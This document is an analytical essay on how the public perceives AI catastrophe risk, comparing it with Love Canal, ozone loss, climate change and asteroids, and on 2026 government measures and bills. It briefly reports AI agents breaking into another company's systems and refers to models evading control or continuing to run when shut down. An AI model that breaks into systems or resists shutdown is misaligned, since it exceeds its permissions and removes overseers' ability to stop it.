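Even a speaker people would normally distrust may persuade them when he seems to argue against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster and her colleagues, a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker prosecutors but quite persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. A company head who warns about his own product might be more persuasive for the same reason, unless listeners suspect that he is advertising it or trying to burden competitors. Listeners have less reason to suspect this of a researcher who resigns over the danger, because he gives up a salary.

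The same reasoning may help explain the second round of focus groups. OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into another company's systems was embarrassing, so people who distrust OpenAI had less reason to doubt the admission than to doubt a prediction. Quinnipiac also found that 86% of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Most people seem to want someone else to check the companies rather than rely on the companies' own warnings or reassurances.

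## AI compared with environmental and toxic risks

Most people also learned about toxic waste, ozone loss and climate change from experts. Governments acted on each of them, sometimes before scientists had observed any harm and sometimes long after. Comparing them with AI helps separate what is peculiar to AI from what is common to any danger people cannot easily see. Pollsters have asked people to rank AI against some of these dangers.

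### AI's place among the causes of extinction

In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine ways humanity could end. AI came fifth by the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Later that month Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans to pick the most likely cause from a shorter list, and AI came last of the five specific threats. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll in which people could pick up to three causes from a list of eleven, and AI again came fifth.

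| Threat | Concerned about it, April 2023 (YouGov) | Single likeliest cause, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Among up to three likeliest, August 2025 (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 42% | 55% |
| Climate change | 52% | second place | 34% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 8% | 26% |
| Asteroid | 37% | third place | 22% |
| AI | 46% | 4% | 16% |
| AI's figure as a share of the nuclear one | 70% | 10% | 29% |

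AI trails nuclear war by the most when people could choose only one cause. Its low rank there shows only that few people put it first, and the rest may still take the danger seriously.

The order also depends on whether pollsters ask about concern or likelihood. In YouGov's 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth by concern but seventh by likelihood. An act of God moved above AI in the likelihood ranking because 62% of respondents thought one was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, though only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some people are not concerned about an ending they believe God intends.

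Younger adults are more likely than older adults to fear AI and climate change, but about equally likely to fear nuclear weapons. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov found a gap about as large for climate change and none for nuclear weapons. Older Americans lived through the Cold War, which may be why they fear nuclear weapons as much as younger people do.

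All three polls predate the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

### What kind of danger AI feels like

Slovic's psychometric studies tried to explain why people rank some dangers above others by measuring how much dread a hazard causes and how unknown it seems. No published study appears to rate AI catastrophe on both dimensions alongside nuclear power, chemicals and climate change. In theory, AI catastrophe should score high on both, close to a reactor accident.

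Chatbots have almost the opposite risk profile to superintelligence, since they are familiar and people choose to use them. People may dread superintelligence more, as they dreaded nuclear power more than X-rays. If so, a survey question about "AI" alone would combine two very different hazards.

The closest available evidence comes from a survey of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, the latter mostly from Germany. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports their views on 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person saw 15 of the statements and rated how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The table shows average ratings, converted to a scale from −100 to +100.

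| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likely: public | Likely: experts | Risky: public | Risky: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 |
| decides on medical treatments | 30 | 47 | 46 | 13 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 | 25 | 35 | 19 |

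The experts thought most of the developments were more likely than the public did, but the destruction of humanity much less likely. The German public rated that outcome as slightly less risky than letting AI decide on medical treatments. People may have given it a lower risk rating because they thought extinction improbable. But they also rated it as less negative than misuse by criminals (−43 against −66), even though they were told to assume for this question that it would happen. That makes no sense if taken literally, but participants gave 75 ratings in about ten minutes, so many of them probably reported a quick impression.

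These ratings do not resemble the dread that people felt about nuclear reactors. But they are weak evidence that people do not dread AI in the same way, because nobody in the study rated a reactor for comparison. Also, only about 232 members of the public and 25 experts rated each statement.

The averages across all 71 statements are more reliable. Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and were less negative overall (−4 against −20). Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how people combine risk (R) and benefit (B) into an overall view (V), with all three on a scale from −1 to 1:

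Public: V = −0.036 − 0.361R + 0.703B

Experts: V = −0.101 − 0.195R + 0.623B

The public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts about a third. This might suggest that the two groups disagree because experts care less about risk. But putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives

V = −0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) ≈ −0.20

which is almost exactly the public's own score. The groups disagree because they see different amounts of risk and benefit, not because they weigh them differently. Benefit matters more here. By the experts' formula it accounts for about 13 of the 16 points between the groups, and risk for 3.

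People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for the experts, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found the same pattern for other technologies in 1994, which suggests that people often judge risk and benefit from one general feeling about a technology.

### Four dangers side by side

AI looks less ordinary when the comparison turns from people's feelings to the evidence they could have.

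| | Toxic waste | Ozone loss | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the senses detect it? | Sometimes, by smell or colour | No | Heatwaves and floods, but hardly the long-term trend | No |
| Has it already done harm? | Yes, though often hard to prove at a particular site | Yes, through more ultraviolet light | Yes | No, only smaller incidents |
| Is there a dose-response relation or a physical model? | Yes, mostly from animals and exposed workers | Yes, the chemistry of chlorine | Yes, the physics of greenhouse gases | None that experts agree on |
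| Who are the identifiable victims? | Families near the site | People with skin cancer, though nobody can tell which cases it caused | People caught in extreme weather, who might have suffered some of it anyway | Nobody yet |
| How long is the delay? | Years to decades | Decades | Decades to centuries | Unknown, and possibly short |
| Who measures it? | Government agencies, universities and companies | Governments and universities | Governments and universities | Mostly the developers |

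The biggest difference between AI catastrophe and ozone loss is that scientists have no model for predicting AI catastrophe. The lack of past harm is only a partial difference, because ozone loss was also only a prediction when scientists first warned about it. The danger from AI is invisible, but people can't see the ozone layer either.

A dose-response relation links the amount of a substance to the harm it does. For chemicals that cause cancer, regulators often assume that the extra risk is proportional to the dose:

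extra risk = slope × dose

If a lifetime of drinking contaminated water adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer, a town of 50,000 people would expect about five extra cases. Removing nine-tenths of the contamination would reduce the expected number to 0.5. The assumed risk per unit of dose may be badly wrong, because it often comes from studies of animals given much larger doses, but officials can at least estimate what a clean-up would achieve.

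Nobody knows what the equivalent of a dose is for AI. It could be the computing power that goes into a model, the number of people who use it, or how much it can do without supervision. Halving the number of chatbot users would not obviously halve the chance of extinction, since a single system might be enough to cause it.

### Intuitive toxicology

People judged poisons by taste, smell and appearance long before there were toxicologists. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic called this "intuitive toxicology" in a 1992 study that compared the views of the American public with those of members of the Society of Toxicology. The toxicologists thought the harm from a chemical depended on the dose. The public was much less sensitive to dose and tended to regard a chemical as either dangerous or safe. Many people thought even a small exposure to a carcinogen would probably cause cancer.

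Some of the public's doubts about chemicals had a better basis. The toxicologists disagreed sharply among themselves about whether animal studies can predict effects on people, and those in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those at universities and government agencies did. Kraus and her colleagues concluded that disputes over chemicals may come as much from the limits of the science as from the public's misconceptions.

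Someone who applied all-or-nothing thinking about toxins to AI would treat every AI system as dangerous, whether it sorts photographs or designs proteins. That is a mistake about present harms, because some systems are far more dangerous than others. It is less of a mistake about extinction, because if one sufficiently capable system could permanently escape human control, having only a few such systems would not make people much safer. Toxicologists can correct the public about pesticides because they know something about how harm rises with dose, but AI researchers can't do the same for AI until they know whether the danger rises gradually or appears all at once.

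Employers also seem to influence experts differently in the two fields. Toxicologists who worked for industry were less worried about the risks than other toxicologists, whereas some of the strongest warnings about AI come from people who work for the developers or have just left them.

### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Between 1942 and 1953, Hooker Chemical buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar, with a warning in the deed about the waste. The board built a school there, and developers built houses nearby. In the 1970s heavy rain and snow raised the water table, and residents smelled chemicals and found sludge in their cellars. A local newspaper investigated, and Lois Gibbs, a mother who lived there, organised her neighbours. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner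 declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave. President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency days later, and the state moved out more than 200 families.

Hundreds of families a few streets away stayed. In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that a pilot study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study lacked a proper control group, and other scientists soon criticised it. But residents were frightened and angry enough to hold two EPA officials hostage for several hours. Within days, Carter declared a second emergency that let the remaining families leave. That December, Congress passed the Superfund law, which taxed oil and chemical companies to pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites and made polluters liable even for dumping that had been legal at the time.

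The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued in 1999 that public alarm about Love Canal was stronger than the evidence justified. They described it as an availability cascade, in which a few people express fear, news coverage makes the danger easier to recall, and more people then come to believe in it and talk about it. Some people treat others' fear as evidence, while others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem heartless. Kuran and Sunstein thought the result was an expensive law aimed at a fairly small danger.

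Later research partly supports them. New York State followed former residents for decades and found no more cancer overall than it expected. It did find more birth defects among children whose mothers had lived there, although the numbers were small.

Small numbers make it hard to prove harm or to rule it out. If 200 births in a neighbourhood would normally include six babies with birth defects, the number would reach 11 or more by chance about 4% of the time, so researchers might take 11 as the point at which to suspect a cause. If pollution raised the rate by half, the expected number would be nine, and researchers using that threshold would still miss the effect about 71% of the time.

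Kuran and Sunstein were right that the evidence of 1980 was weak. But better evidence would have taken many years to collect, and parents had to decide whether to stay in the meantime. They could also smell the chemicals in their own houses, so they weren't relying only on news coverage.

A cascade could inflate fear of AI too, and there is no physical sign, such as a smell, that might confirm the fear or ease it. In 2023, however, Americans had little social reason to exaggerate their fear. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of them thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years. When it asked people how many others believed this, the median guess was 13%, so someone who wanted to fit in would have played the danger down. That pressure may have changed since then, as worry has become more common. Cascades can also spread calm, if people keep quiet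 about a danger for fear of sounding foolish.

### What the EPA's own experts feared

In 1987 about 75 of the EPA's managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems in a report called *Unfinished Business*. They judged that radon in houses, ozone loss and global warming posed relatively high risks and that hazardous waste sites posed lower ones, but the agency devoted little effort to the first three and a great deal to the waste sites. Its priorities matched opinion polls better than they matched its own experts' risk estimates.

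The experts had poor data for many of the problems and relied heavily on judgement. They also rated the risk that remained under existing controls, so waste sites may have ranked low partly because the EPA was already dealing with them. A national total also counts a danger spread thinly over the whole country the same as one concentrated on a few streets, which many people would consider unfair.

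Even so, the report suggests that public pressure leads governments to focus on dangers with identifiable culprits, victims or locations. Radon lacks a culprit, and in 1987 global warming lacked obvious victims. AI catastrophe has possible culprits but no victims or location, so by this pattern it should attract less official effort than experts on it would like. Ozone depletion is the exception, since governments acted on it early.

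### Ozone: acting on a prediction

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

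The chlorine atom emerges unchanged from the second step and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss from CFCs.

Scientists could still test parts of the argument. They had already found CFCs in the air far from any factory, and they could measure the reactions in a laboratory. Within a few years, instruments on balloons detected chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) in the stratosphere. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in 1976. By then many Americans had stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in nearly all of them.

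This action addressed a danger that had not yet been observed, but it was limited. Most other countries did not follow, and manufacturers found more uses for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics. In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss, and the issue became less urgent.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. The models had not predicted anything like it, and researchers disagreed about the cause. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were then flying over Antarctica, and their strongest evidence that chlorine caused the loss came out only after the signing. Governments later tightened the treaty to a complete phase-out.

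The American ban therefore came before anyone had observed depletion. The treaty followed the discovery of the ozone hole, which was alarming but not yet fully explained. It is hard to tell how much the hole contributed to the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its influence on the talks, and countries had agreed on a framework for a treaty two months before the discovery. But newspapers could now print a picture of the damage, and the hole may have made a strict agreement easier for governments to defend at home.

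Several things made ozone loss easier to address than AI risk. The theory of ozone depletion predicted intermediate steps that a chemist could check, while AI researchers don't agree on which steps lead to catastrophe. CFCs were useful but replaceable, and deodorant makers could switch to another gas or sell a roll-on. An AI developer can't replace a dangerous ability with a safe one as easily, because knowledge that helps a model design a medicine may also help it design a virus. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, fought the science for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. Ozone loss was also gradual, so governments could start with a weak treaty and strengthen it as they learned more.

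AI shares one of the features that made the ozone problem easier to solve. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few build the most capable AI models, so governments know whom to regulate. The ozone case also shows that democracies sometimes act before people have died. It suggests that they can act on a prediction when scientists can test its parts and the first step requires little sacrifice from voters.

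### Climate change: agreement without equal concern

Climate scientists agree on the cause of global warming much more closely than AI researchers agree on the risk of extinction from AI. They can point to a physical model, more than a century of temperature records and harm that is already visible. Public concern in the United States has still divided by party. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans put climate change among the most likely causes of human extinction. The figures for nuclear war were 56% and 55%.

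Someone can accept that people are warming the planet and still doubt that it will end humanity, so the poll doesn't measure whether people believe the scientists. Knowing more science doesn't remove the divide over climate change. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans by Dan Kahan and his colleagues, people who knew more science and were better with numbers were slightly less worried about climate change on average. More knowledge went with more worry among egalitarian communitarians and with less worry among hierarchical individualists. Kahan argued that knowledgeable people are better at finding reasons for what their group already believes.

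If that is right, AI researchers could reach a consensus on extinction risk and still not persuade half of the country. In 2025 AI had not yet divided people in this way. In the same YouGov poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, a gap barely larger than chance could explain. The three-choice limit may also account for part of the gap, because a Democrat who uses one choice on climate change has fewer left for AI. Rethink Priorities saw a similar pattern in 2023, when some of the Republicans who did not choose climate change seemed to choose AI instead. Since then liberals have become more worried about AI, but conservatives have not.

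Agreement on climate policy also depends heavily on who bears the burden. Cutting emissions affects what people drive, how they heat their houses and whether a coal town keeps its jobs, and most of the benefit goes to people who live later or elsewhere. Slowing the most advanced AI would, for now, burden most voters much less. That could make it easier to agree on, at least until more people's jobs and savings depend on AI companies.

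### Votes against data centres

Americans have so far voted against AI mainly by opposing data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, voters backed restrictions or rejected projects in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts after the November 2026 elections.

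Other tallies differ slightly because they cover different sets of measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November, while the total of 46 out of 47 covers the whole year up to 13 November (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

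These places were not a random sample of the country. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so opponents had often organised before anyone voted. But opposition is also common elsewhere. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed nationally in August 2026 opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans.

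When the survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of the answers mentioned environmental damage, and one respondent feared a "catastrophic" drain on the region's water. Another 15% mentioned noise and other effects on quality of life. In Ohio, researchers told FOX 2 Detroit that people in cities, suburbs and farming areas were equally worried about electricity bills and the power grid. TrueDot's respondents had also put bills ahead of harms from AI.

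Some of the objections resemble those at Love Canal. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reports that residents doubted whether researchers had sufficiently studied the long-term effects of living near such large facilities. Mother Jones connects the votes to a longer struggle over who has to live beside polluting industry. It traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. It also reports that nearly 80% of voters backed restrictions in Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks.

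Unlike an AI catastrophe, a data centre has a known location and owner, and its neighbours can hear it. Its burden can be measured, so a town can set a legal limit. Many of the Midwestern measures capped electricity demand at 25 megawatts, and others imposed a 180-day pause. Voters knew what they were voting on, even if some could not say how much noise was too much.

They could also accept the burden if the terms suited them. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote was about financing, and construction had already begun, so it does not show that the town would have chosen the project from the start. But people who see data centres as a step towards extinction seem very unlikely to vote to finance one.

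People may also vote against data centres because they cannot vote against superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety says it is hard to tell how much fears of job losses, harm to children or loss of human control influenced the results. Researchers could find out by asking similar groups of voters about either a data centre or a factory with the same noise, jobs and demand for water and power. If more people rejected the data centre, the difference would reflect their feelings about AI itself. A third group could be asked about a data centre for streaming films, to separate dislike of AI from dislike of technology companies.

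Whatever the motive, local bans on data centres are a poor defence against AI catastrophe. A town that turns away a data centre avoids nearly all of the local burden, such as noise and water use, but faces almost the same risk from AI as before. The company can build the same computers in another state or country, and according to the Center for AI Safety, developers can also improve their models by using their existing computers more efficiently.

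## How governments act on a catastrophe that has not happened

Towns can keep out data centres, but only a state or national government can make an AI company test its models or withhold one. Several governments now require tests and reports, and members of the US Congress have proposed bills that would let officials block a model's release.

### Four levels of uptake

Governments can take up a risk at four levels:

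- recognition: an official assessment names the danger
- monitoring: a public body studies it
- duties: companies must test for it and report what they find
- limits: officials can forbid or stop an activity because of it

Resistance tends to grow as governments move from recognizing the risk to imposing limits. Recognizing it takes little more than a report, while a limit can force a company to give up its best product. Governments can also reverse measures they have already taken. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the federal government, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

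### Open windows and organised experts

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly act on some problems after ignoring them for years. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, often because of an accident or a worrying statistic. In the solution stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes long before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy becomes likely when all three streams meet. Kingdon called this an open window, and it tends to close quickly.

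In 1992 Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Politicians who don't understand a technical danger turn to such a network, and its members may then take government posts and write the policy. Haas had found that Mediterranean countries did more to control marine pollution when ecologists had gained influence inside the government.

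If Haas is right, policy should follow agreement among experts and their access to officials, whereas on Kingdon's account it can change even when the science has not. The revocation of Biden's order fits Kingdon's account better, because the presidency had changed hands between 2023 and 2025 but no discovery had shown AI to be safe.

Britain fits Haas's theory better. Its government announced an international AI safety summit in June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement, and opened its AI Safety Institute that November with researchers recruited from companies and universities. No disaster or election prompted either step. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also wanted Britain to lead in a new field, so a follower of Kingdon could say that the politics were favourable. Kingdon's theory is weak in this respect, because almost any decision looks afterwards like a meeting of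 three streams. Haas's theory is hard to apply to AI because AI researchers don't share beliefs about what would cause a catastrophe, so by his definition they are hardly one community.

### Asteroids as a precedent

In July 1994, about twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Some left dark marks as wide as the Earth in its clouds. Astronomers already knew about the danger from impacts, but now anyone could see photographs of one on another planet.

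Astronomers could also put a number on it. At the time they estimated that an object large enough to ruin harvests worldwide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years and might kill a quarter of humanity. Someone who lives for 70 years would then have a chance of dying this way of about

70 × (1 / 500,000) × (1 / 4) ≈ 1 in 29,000

A 1992 report for NASA had already proposed a telescope search, so a solution was ready when a congressional committee asked NASA for a plan in the same month as the Jupiter impacts. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across.

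The search was cheap, at about $4 million a year for much of the 2000s. It also reduced the estimated risk without deflecting any asteroids, because each one found to have a harmless orbit could be ruled out as a threat. By 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981 large near-Earth asteroids, and none of those 911 was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Because asteroids are a natural hazard, nobody had a business reason to oppose the search.

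Progress slowed when the search became more expensive. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. Meeting that goal realistically required a space telescope costing over a billion dollars, and by the deadline NASA had found fewer than half.

The precedent is an encouraging sign that governments can recognize and monitor the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it offers little evidence about whether they will impose duties and limits. Governments acted on a catastrophe that no one had experienced, but scientists could count the objects that might cause it, and the first step cost very little. Nobody can count the AI systems that might escape control, and holding back a powerful model is expensive for its developer.

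### What governments have done about AI

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction, including threats from emerging technologies. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in October 2024. It covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and severe climate change.

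Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, monitors the danger but has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its American counterpart is weaker still. AP's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts the American centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. More recently, according to two former officials, the White House asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians suppress findings, while others hope it will bring the centre attention and money.

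The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, so the Act reaches the fourth level on paper.

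California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about such dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left this out. Illinois legislators took up the same subject in SB 315.

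"Catastrophic" means something much smaller in these laws than in the extinction statement. California's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a weapon or evaded its developer's control. A company can comply by preparing only for disasters far smaller than extinction. But small and large disasters may begin the same way, so the reports could still be useful.

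The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. By July 2026, legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, while Trump had issued orders meant to limit the states' ability to pass such laws (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). His administration has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. An order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026), but it gives officials no authority to approve or block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House settled the testing procedure in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains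 hidden*, 2026).

On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and set up a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal way to enforce these promises. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

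Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force told AI companies to report incidents. One of its tasks is to work out whether existing liability law covers harm done by AI.

| Measure | Level | Legal force | State in early December 2026 |
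|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Recognition | Binds federal agencies | Assessment published in 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Monitoring | No power over companies | Operating since 2023 |
| US order of June 2026 | Monitoring | Voluntary for companies | Testing procedure settled in August |
| White House accord | Resembles duties | Voluntary | First deadline on 31 December |
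| California's SB 53 | Duties | Binding | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Duties, with power to impose limits | Binding | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills in Congress | Duties and limits | None yet | Proposed |

### The bills that would set limits

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American bills in the last row, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before each release. The article says this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the "voluntary" review may be hard to refuse. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. SAFE, which the article considers the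 strongest, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, which could stop fully automated AI research. But most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Other bills start with prohibition. The proposed ban on superintelligence that 68% of likely voters supported in September has since reached both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Existing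 systems may already have some of these abilities to a degree, so a court could find that the ban covers systems few people would call superintelligent.

Kingdon's theory describes the sequence of events in 2026 well. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER bill in June, so a proposed solution already existed before the break-in at Hugging Face. The summer's incidents then supplied the problem. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties put forward proposals. The politics were still unfavourable in mid-September, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. Democrats won both houses in November, and within a month more ambitious bills were circulating.

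Governments can also become more willing to act for reasons that have little to do with the danger. AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that the sense of urgency in Congress grew in December after hearings about links between the head of the chip maker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy. The scandal concerned chips reaching China rather than human extinction, but it made legislators less willing to trust the industry to police itself. AP still found no clear agreement on which ideas could become law.

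### California's argument about evidence

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down completely, and could not have released any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill's rules depended on a model's size and cost and not on how people used it.

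Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group nevertheless argued that policymakers need not observe every harm before preparing for it. For example, the group wrote, nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would do extensive damage.

The nuclear example is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because physicists had a theory good enough to stand in for experience and AI researchers have no comparable theory. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had measured how uranium and plutonium split and had run a chain reaction in Chicago. Even so, the scientists' bets on the size of the explosion ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT.

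The experts also recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report incidents and accept outside checks, so that the state would have better evidence later. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of this advice.

No AI catastrophe happened between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. Models had become more capable, and the experts had made it politically safer for him to sign a bill, but the biggest difference was what the bills required. SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market, while SB 53 mostly makes companies publish and report information. Newsom seems to have needed less evidence for a more modest measure, much as Congress did with asteroids.

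The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for research to produce conclusive evidence, a sudden advance may leave them too little time to respond.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, officials who restrict people's freedom owe them reasons they can examine, and an expert's hunch expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. They favour measures that make sense whatever the probability of extinction, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

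Early rules can also restrict the wrong models. Suppose a legislature had shared OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 in 2019 and banned every model at least as large. The ban would have covered models far weaker than the ones hundreds of millions of people now use, and it might have missed a dangerous model that was smaller but better designed.

In a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evidence-based AI policy, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that the available evidence depends on earlier policy. Companies decide what to test and publish, so a government that waits for proof lets the industry it may want to regulate influence when regulation begins. The tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades by demanding more proof. Casper and his colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, document risks and report incidents.

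This is a good argument for the second and third levels. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most such rules, because learning what a model does is useful at almost any probability of catastrophe. Limits are harder. The original FRONTIER bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", but somebody would have to decide which test results meet that description, probably within days and over the objections of the developer's lawyers.

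### Where cost-benefit analysis stops helping

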